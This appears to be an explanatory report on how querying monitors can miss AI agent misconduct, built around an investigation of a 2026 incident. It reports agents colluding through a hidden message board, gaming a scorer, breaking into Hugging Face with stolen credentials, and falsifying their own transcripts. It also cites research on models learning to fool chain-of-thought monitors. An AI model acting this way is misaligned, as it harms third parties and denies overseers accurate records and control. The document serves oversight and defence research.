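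A first trial has begun at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months there. They will examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert oversight during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Under a separate agreement, METR will look for misconduct that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it will choose its own searches within the agreed access.

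In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as employees, but the agreements grant each group only selected models, data and records, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research may explain how any removal affects its conclusions and name the questions it could not assess. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, cover the monitoring of internal agents and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly.

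## A case: investigating the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, the internal server they installed software from. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked, and between July 11 and 13 they gained administrator-level access to parts of its production systems.

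OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The researchers had far more text than they could read, so their conclusions depend on how they and OpenAI selected the records and on how well AI models read them.

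### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first narrowed the logs by date, limiting the investigation to June 26 through July 13. This left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had also replaced its copy of Artifactory on July 6, which erased the messages on an earlier board. Nearly everything the investigators read therefore dates from July 7 or later.

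Three filters then determined what they saw:

| Filter | Kept | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Search for signs of intrusion | About 285 transcripts | Agents whose part in the attack left none of the listed signs |
| Search for the main board's address, in ExploitGym runs of two models from July 7 to 13 | 1,196 transcripts | Agents that used only other channels, and other models |
| Board entries whose names begin with "zz" | 1.2 million of about 20 million entries | Messages that did not follow the naming convention |

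OpenAI ran the first search with a list of signs that looked sensible, including Hugging Face's web domain, the vulnerabilities used in the attack and the address of the message board. On their second visit, the investigators tested the result by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agent for only three of those.

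OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to an author in the 285 transcripts, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Because the tracing missed some matches, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%. A search designed to find the intrusion had therefore missed the authors of most messages about it.

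The investigators had asked for broader data two days before that visit. They had offered to continue without it if their report could describe the gap. OpenAI initially chose that option because reconstructing the full data would take much longer. After the tracing test, OpenAI assembled a larger set and invited the investigators back.

The second search was much simpler. It kept every ExploitGym transcript from those dates that contained the board's address followed by "zz", which gave 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had to guess how an agent would describe the attack, because using the board usually left this text in the transcript. The request number in the deleted-backup example was useful for the same reason.

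The two overlapping sets contain about 1,300 transcripts in total, so the simple search for the board's address missed roughly 100 of the original 285. The agents in those transcripts may have used other channels, or their runs may have fallen outside the chosen dates. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also communicated through another board on Artifactory, through descriptive fields attached to stored files, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself.

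The larger set let the investigators correct some basic misunderstandings. "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others, not a phase of some joint project as they had thought. They also learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of the tool results in their own transcripts.

### Twenty million entries on the board

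The agents wrote messages in the names of folders they created in one of Artifactory's storage areas. They began the names with "zz" because their usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so these folders appeared at the top. OpenAI copied the whole area, about 20 million files and folders, and the investigators worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz".

Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Software reassembled or identified 5,855 files and found about 63,000 separate messages. Another 82,000 entries fit no category. Wijk and colleagues think most of those are also file fragments, with perhaps a few thousand messages among them.

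An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators examine the 18.8 million entries without the prefix, and they concluded that the entries did not look like deliberate communication. Based on a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol, over 90% appeared to be traces of agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, for example by trying to reach outside websites.

A sample of this kind can show what most of the entries are, but it is a weak test for rare messages. If a random sample of 1,000 entries contained no messages, then by the 3/*n* rule up to 0.3% of the remainder could still be messages. That is about 56,000 entries, nearly as many as the investigators found with the prefix. Searching the remainder for the names of known agents would be a stronger test, since messages often included those names.

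### What the 100 traced messages can show

On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 random messages from July 7 to 13, excluding shared files. An analysis agent searched the full set of about 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each message. Wijk and colleagues give these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action | 93 |
| Found the likely author, whose transcript ends before the message | 3 |
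| Found the author, whose activity at that point was lost in a reset | 2 |
| Found the likely author but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that posted the message, but not the posting | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, although the accompanying text gives 93 messages with an action and six more with only an author. One message probably appears in two rows, since an automatic script posted it about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended. On that reading, the search found 99 authors and 93 actions:

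```
                                found        95% confidence interval
author is in the dataset        99 of 100    94.6% to almost 100%
action is in the transcripts    93 of 100    86.1% to 97.1%
```

From the first result, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. From the second, they estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of those agents' activity. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased some actions, and some transcripts stopped early. A separate calculation suggested that resets alone had removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

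Both conclusions are reasonable best estimates, but with a sample of only 100, they could be off by a considerable amount. At the unfavorable ends of the intervals, agents outside the dataset could have written about 3,400 of the 63,000 messages, and the transcripts could lack the actions behind about 8,800. An investigator could name the participants from the dataset with some confidence, but should be less confident in claiming that a participant never did a particular thing.

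The test also has a limitation that a larger sample would not fix. The investigators sampled messages from main-board entries that began with "zz", and OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they contained that board's address and "zz". An agent that wrote a sampled message would therefore almost always have a matching transcript. The test could detect damaged transcripts or a search that had skipped some runs, but not agents that communicated only elsewhere.

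OpenAI estimates that this storage area held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorized communication through Artifactory. The investigators consider that estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that channels outside Artifactory carried only a small share, but those scans covered only the transcripts that the filters had already selected.

The tracing could contain errors. On the second visit, the investigators' analysis agent traced three of the 15 attack messages, but OpenAI later traced six of them in the same transcripts. Missed matches like these make a dataset look less complete than it is, and false matches would make it look more complete.

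The investigators tested their timeline in a similar way. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so an analysis agent estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the clock. When the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

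### Reading through analysis agents

Even 1,300 transcripts were too many for people to read. At the reading rate used earlier, three people working ten hours a day for six days would finish little more than one transcript of three million tokens, and many of the 1,300 were longer. Wijk and colleagues therefore used agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed layers of sub-agents, and spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though some of it paid for work on the message board.

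The main method was a "sweep" for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript one context window at a time, listed the most relevant entries, and rated each from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote a report. The researchers read the reports and checked some of the original passages.

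Models read everything in the dataset, while people mostly saw summaries of what the models had picked out. The agents' summaries were too long, at well over a thousand pages. They were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the main findings. The researchers ran twelve sweeps on the full dataset but had no time to use much of the analysis from three of them, including the one on evading security checks.

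A sweep could also miss the behavior it was meant to find. One sweep for communication outside the main board missed messages hidden in the descriptive fields of stored files. A different sweep, for attempts to delete messages, found those hidden messages. The results also depended on how strictly the model interpreted its instructions. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier, looser versions, which also counted some other tampering, had put the figure near 50%.

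### Where the errors arose

The errors in this investigation cover all five stages at which a monitor can miss something. Assigning them takes some judgment, because the investigators describe a few of them only briefly:

| Error | Stage |
|---|---|
| Resets and early cut-offs removed actions from transcripts | Recording |
| The first search left out the authors of most attack messages | Retrieval |
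| An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure | Retrieval |
| An analysis agent reported differences between two datasets that did not exist | Summary |
| An analysis agent's account of a malicious code change did not make the deception clear | Summary |
| A sweep for falsified tool results missed several known cases | Noticing |
| A second analysis agent played down the malicious code change | Judgment |

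The invented differences are a false finding rather than a miss, but they belong with the summaries because the agent distorted what the records contained. The researchers did not notice for some time that the figure was missing data. A chart made from part of a dataset can look as convincing as one made from all of it, so somebody has to compare the number of records in the chart with the number in the source.

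The sweep for falsified tool results found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. It missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues think the main reason for the misses is that the falsification was complicated and happened in background programs, which the model had trouble following. Missing pieces of transcripts may also have contributed, so some of the misses may be due to incomplete recording.

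An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made it look like a routine diagnostic test. The first analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second analysis agent review the write-up, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the first analysis agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

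The second agent appears to have known the relevant facts and excused them, so searching for more records would not have helped. It had also treated approval from other attackers as if it were permission. Both analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues found that this model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They suspect this made their report too charitable in places, and that it may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents it describes were. They saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied, though they could not rule out deliberate distortion.

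METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which the investigators cite, had already found that agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. The July investigation adds examples from a setting where experts could not simply redo the work. Better instructions helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

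They also conclude that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. The reading speeds support this. Three people could have read a small random sample of short passages, which might have shown that many agents were attacking Hugging Face, but they could hardly have followed one agent's discovery through hundreds of other transcripts.

The finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack is therefore more secure than the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. The first is based on a sweep of nearly all the relevant transcripts, and the messages and OpenAI's own investigation support it. The second is based on a model failing to find examples, and the same model had described one deceptive act too charitably.

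### What hindsight made easier

The investigators started with advantages that a routine monitor lacks. They knew that an attack had happened, roughly when, and which company the agents had attacked. By the third visit, they also had the address of the message board, which made a nearly complete search possible. A monitor running on July 8 would have had no reason to search for that address, because the main board was just being created.

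The share of misconduct was also unusually high. More than half of the agents that used the board joined the attack, so a model that flagged one of them for joining was likely to be right. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human was closer to routine monitoring because that behavior was rare. It returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Routine monitoring this close would also be expensive. At $300 per run, examining 20,000 runs would cost $6 million.

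Routine monitoring had nevertheless produced warnings. OpenAI's technical report says that on June 27 a security tool detected a program probing many network connections. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

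Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. A third alert, on July 19, led OpenAI to discover the next day that its agents might be responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In June, at least, responders had found the message board but underestimated its importance, so a better search would not have changed their decision.

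OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, which had focused on internal coding rather than research runs. The company reports that the current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying what the agents had done, so it is evidence about this incident only.

The response rules may matter as much as the monitor. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects staff who receive a page to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the page is a false alarm. In June, an evaluation could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

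## Whether a monitored agent can influence what is retrieved

A search can miss a record because of how the agent happens to write, what its training rewarded, or what it is trying to do. The argument that an agent could influence what its monitor retrieves has three premises:

- Agents write much of the text that a search engine indexes.
- The records that a search returns depend on that text.
- An agent may come to avoid flags, because training rewarded it for doing so or because a flag would get in the way of its goals.

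If all three premises hold, the evidence a monitor sees depends partly on the agent it is checking. Each premise is only partly true, however. The conclusion is also an inference from research on related questions, because no published experiment appears to measure this effect for a monitor that queries logs.

### How much of the log an agent writes

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the contents of a log. Of these, the agent writes its own messages, reasoning and tool calls, but not the user's prompt or the timestamps. Some tool results also contain text the agent wrote, for example when it opens a file it wrote earlier.

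In the invented backup investigation, the agent chose few of the words that mattered:

| Record | Recorded by | What the agent worded |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of `customers-1130.tar` | Storage service | Nothing |
| `keep_days 30 -> 0` | Configuration service | Nothing, though it chose the new value |
| `run_script tidy.sh` | Agent software | The tool call, and perhaps the script's name |
| "Cleanup on db-04 is finished." | Agent software | Everything |

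Records made by other systems can still contain text the agent wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating intrusions, points out that cloud providers copy some text from incoming requests into their logs word for word, so whoever sends a request controls that part of the log.

The wording of an agent's logs strongly affects what a ranked search of free text retrieves. It does not affect a random draw from a complete list of runs, or an exact filter on a run number, provided that software other than the agent assigns the number.

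### Influence without intent

An agent's wording can affect what a search retrieves even if the agent has no tendency to avoid being flagged. If two agents both delete old backups, and one writes "removed the old backups" while the other writes "tidied up retention", a search for deleted backups will probably rank the first message higher.

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares retrieval to searching across languages when one model writes the documents and a different model writes the queries. It also cites evidence that rankers built on language models favor text written by language models. If that holds for logs, an agent's own account of its work could outrank a terse system record that contradicts it.

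Wording is therefore one reason recall can change when a company switches to a new agent. To check whether it has changed, an overseer can have both agents carry out the same planted cases and compare how many the monitor finds from each.

### What training can teach

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If a flag lowers the reward, the model can raise its reward just as much by producing text that draws fewer flags as by behaving better.

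*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on programming tasks with two visible tests and one hidden test. The model could earn the task reward with a general solution or with code that worked only for the visible tests. A monitor read the model's reasoning, and the model earned more reward when the monitor judged it honest. For roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, the model cheated less. It then went back to cheating, with reasoning that fooled the monitor.

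On two other sets of tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward did not depend on the monitor's verdict. It fell further when the reward included the verdict. Misleading text can therefore develop without any pressure to avoid flags.

The researchers countered this with an extra reward for reasoning that helps to predict the answer. Before scaling and capping, it is roughly:

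```
extra reward = log P(answer | its own reasoning)
             − log [average P(answer | reasoning from each of 16 attempts)]
```

Reasoning that describes a general solution does little to predict code that works only for two tests, so it receives little reward. With this reward term, the model stopped cheating on the programming tasks and never began cheating on a set of math problems. On a third set, which involved translating math into formal code, it cheated less but did not stop.

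Similar training can also partly correct a model that has already learned to evade a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), it raised such a model's rate of genuinely correct solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning did not help much, since the monitor then caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

AI companies have sometimes accidentally exposed models' reasoning to rewards during training. Anthropic did this with about 8% of the reasoning in training Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had similar accidents. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it found no clear loss of monitorability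 but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

None of this research involved a monitor that searches. The closest evidence about search comes from web pages competing for a high rank. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to revise short documents to rank first for a given query. The models saw the order of the results but not the ranking formula. In games with five competitors, where each would win 20% of rounds by chance, the best trained model won 60% of rounds against other models and 75% against untrained copies of itself. Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar ranking methods. A model trained on one ranker won 27–29% of rounds on three others, and a model trained on a different ranker won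 44–58%.

A model can therefore learn to affect its rank without information about how the ranker works. But these models were given the query and the ranking after every round, and their goal was to be found. A monitored agent would normally have neither the query nor the rankings, and the experiment did not test whether a model could learn to rank lower.

A company could also create the pressure indirectly. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes GRIFT, a method that reduces detected reward hacking through rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on examples that pass a check. If a company trained its next agent only on runs that a querying monitor had passed, it would be selecting for both good behavior and misconduct that the monitor's searches miss. The number of flags could then fall without a drop in misconduct.

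### Deliberate influence

Wijk and colleagues found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered parts of their own records, though only on a small scale as far as they could tell. In the reasoning they saw, the agents aimed to fool an automated scorer rather than people. This is evidence that an agent may try to affect what an automated reader sees, but these agents were not trying to change search results.

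There is evidence from computer security that misleading logs can deceive an AI that reads them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which misleading telemetry led AI agents that manage computer systems to compromise their own clusters. The researchers wrote the telemetry as outside attackers, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would try to mislead its own monitor. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* identifies similar risks, that AI investigators might adopt an attacker's account of events or report evidence the attacker invented.

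An agent that planned to influence its monitor would probably have to reason about doing so. OpenAI reports that models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, but warns that this may not last.

### When authors respond to the ranking

Search engines usually rank documents by how likely each one is to be relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle, which works well for a fixed collection. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proves that the rule can be suboptimal when authors rewrite their documents in response to the ranking.

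For example, a web page may contain some common material and some valuable information found nowhere else. If the page ranks low for popular queries about the common material, its publisher may cut the unique part to improve the rank. Users can then no longer find that information, even though the search engine ranked every page correctly.

The rule remains optimal when each document covers one topic and all authors write equally well about every topic, but it can fail when either condition is not met. In some of these cases, a ranking with a random element serves users better overall.

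An overseer's search method that does best on last year's logs may therefore do worse on the logs of agents trained since. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, similarly argue that document authors' incentives matter for much more than fighting spam.

Using several queries for the same question might make it harder for an author to settle on one strategy. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) show that when authors compete over several queries, there may be no equilibrium, a state in which no author can gain by being the only one to change a document. The lack of an equilibrium could make a monitor harder to exploit, but the monitor's recall could also keep changing, so the overseer would have to keep measuring it.

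### Two sites and one inspector

A querying monitor that always runs the same searches resembles an inspector who always visits the same site. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, analyze this kind of problem, using the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital commits to a probability of inspecting each target. The employee learns these probabilities and chooses whatever violation pays best:

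```
expected gain = (1 − p) × gain if not inspected
              + p × (gain if inspected − penalty)
```

Here *p* is the chance that the overseer inspects a given target. Suppose an overseer can inspect either storage settings or test files each day, but not both. A violation that escapes inspection earns the agent 30 points in storage settings and 20 in test files, and the overseer loses the same number. The agent earns nothing for a violation that the overseer catches.

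If the overseer always inspects storage settings, the agent breaks the rules on test files and gains 20 every time. If the overseer always inspects test files, the agent gains 30 from storage settings. Now suppose the overseer inspects storage settings on a random 60% of days and test files on the other 40%:

```
storage settings:  0.40 × 30 = 12
test files:        0.60 × 20 = 12
```

The agent gains only 12 on average no matter where it breaks the rules, and the overseer's average loss falls from 20 to 12 with the same number of inspections.

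A penalty can then make violations unprofitable. With a penalty of 25 and inspections split 55% to 45%, the agent loses slightly on average at either site:

```
storage settings:  0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 25 = −0.25
test files:        0.55 × 20 − 0.45 × 25 = −0.25
```

The same penalty would do nothing if the inspections were predictable, because the agent would always choose the other site and never pay it.

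The overseer does not need to keep the probabilities secret, as long as the outcome of each draw remains unpredictable. Blocki and colleagues assume that the person under audit knows the probabilities, because a secure system should not depend on hiding its design.

The example assumes that every inspection catches the violation. If the monitor notices only 80% of violations at the site it inspects, the agent's average gain rises to 5.8 for storage settings and 3.8 for test files, so the penalty no longer deters it. An agent that does not weigh consequences this way may ignore penalties, but random inspections would still catch some of its violations.

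Penalties also have drawbacks. In the hospital, heavy fines could make employees fearful and less productive. If the penalty for an AI agent is stopping its run, a false alarm wastes useful work. If the penalty is a lower reward in training, it pushes the agent to avoid being flagged, the same pressure that led the model in the programming experiment to mislead its monitor.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors, including automated log analysis, each of which can check only certain targets. Randomizing among specialized monitors would not help with a kind of record that none of them can read.

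### What an agent does not know or control

An agent may not know what the monitor searches for. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked hard to get around a transcript check that OpenAI had not implemented. But the agent's ignorance gives the monitor only limited protection, because training can reinforce wording that happens to escape flags even if the agent never learns the queries.

An agent has less control over records held by other systems. In the backup example, the agent could describe its work however it liked, but the configuration service would still record the cut to `keep_days`. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which a defender tries to identify the model and software behind an attack. The defender cannot see the attacker's messages or tool calls, only the network requests and commands that reached the target.

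This protection weakens if the agent gains control of the other system. It also helps only if the monitor searches that system's records, which it may have no reason to do if the agent's own account looks complete.

### Defenses and their costs

The most basic defense is to use software that the agent cannot change to record what it does. *A²E* (2026) describes an auditing system that collects model calls, tool use and other intermediate steps while the agent runs, so a reviewer does not have to rely on the agent's final response. *AgentSpy* works at a lower level, running each task in an isolated environment that records what the agent does at the operating-system level. In the Hugging Face incident, agents could edit logs in their own working environments, but the investigators used transcripts recorded by a different mechanism.

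System-level records are bulky, and they show more about which programs ran than about why. To interpret them, an overseer still needs the agent's messages and instructions, along with shared run numbers to match these to the system-level records.

Tamper-evident logs protect records after software has written them. A common design uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each new fingerprint also covers the one before:

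```
fingerprint 1 = hash(record 1)
fingerprint 2 = hash(record 2 + fingerprint 1)
fingerprint 3 = hash(record 3 + fingerprint 2)
```

Changing record 1 would change all three fingerprints. An overseer who keeps a copy of the last fingerprint on a separate system can detect the change by recalculating the chain. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to find intrusions. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the system's logs and recommends this kind of protection where tampering is possible.

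The chain cannot show whether a record was true when software wrote it, or whether any records are missing. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends finding missing records by comparing the events a program sent with the events the analysis system received. If an agent's software sent 400 events and only 391 arrived, nine are missing. The comparison does not show whether tampering or a fault caused the loss, so somebody has to investigate.

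Storing everything can also be expensive. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that records hold identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full content. This saves space in the log, but a monitor that searches only these records could miss details found only in the full text.

Labels can also show who wrote each part of a record. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes keeping text from outside sources separate from the rest of a record, and stating how much of the system the telemetry covers. For the backup case, a record might look like this:

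```
field      value                    written by
change     p-77 keep_days 30 -> 0   configuration service
reason     "routine housekeeping"   agent, run 0522
coverage   all events received      log collector
```

The monitor could search the whole record, then search again without the fields the agent wrote, and compare the results. It should not discard the agent's text permanently, because the agent's reasoning and messages are often the best evidence of what it was trying to do. Somebody also has to label every log source correctly. Cleaning up untrusted text can still work well. In the experiment with misleading telemetry, a filter that used the structure of the records blocked the attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

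An agent's wording cannot affect which runs are selected if the overseer draws them at random from a complete list that the agent cannot change, such as the job scheduler's list of runs. But people or models must then read many harmless runs.

An overseer can also choose some queries before the monitor reads the agent's account. In the backup case, the monitor would list every cut to a backup policy from the configuration log and check each one against the user's instructions. It would find the change even if the agent's closing message never mentioned backups. But a fixed set of queries is predictable and covers only what somebody anticipated. A monitor could run a few such queries on every batch, choose others at random from a larger set, and use the rest of its budget to follow up on what it finds.

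### A weaker monitor or a less trusted one

Defenses against the agent do not help if the monitor itself conceals what it finds. Using a trusted model as the monitor reduces that risk, but trusted models are often weaker, and weaker models tend to search less well. In Wang and colleagues' intrusion tests, MiniMax-M3 found 59.0% of the provable actions and GPT-6-Astra found 80.3%.

If the weaker model reports everything it finds, the stronger one is the better choice only if it reports a large enough share of what it finds:

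```
0.803 × share reported > 0.590
share reported > 73%
```

This calculation treats every omission as equally harmful. A model that concealed only one record in a hundred could still be the worse choice if that record showed an agent escaping its sandbox.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the Hugging Face transcripts. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. The investigators worried that reading the transcripts could make the model more likely to consider colluding, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

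The agent's own model can sometimes be the best monitor, though it is also the least trusted. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* cites a finding that a model trained to hide meaning in its reasoning was its own best monitor. But current models have limited ability to hide meaning this way, so the researchers expect most errors today to come from the monitor's poor judgment. An overseer can improve that judgment without using the agent's model.

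An overseer can also have a stronger model search the logs and cite the exact records that support its findings, while a trusted model looks up those records and checks that they support the claims. Software outside the stronger model's control can record every query it runs and every result it receives, so the trusted model can also look for evidence that the stronger model left out.

This arrangement makes false accusations and omitted findings easier to catch, but it does not reveal records that the stronger model never searched for. The overseer still needs planted cases and a random sample of runs chosen without that model's help. The trusted model can do some of the reading, because it does not need to search well to judge a run selected for it.
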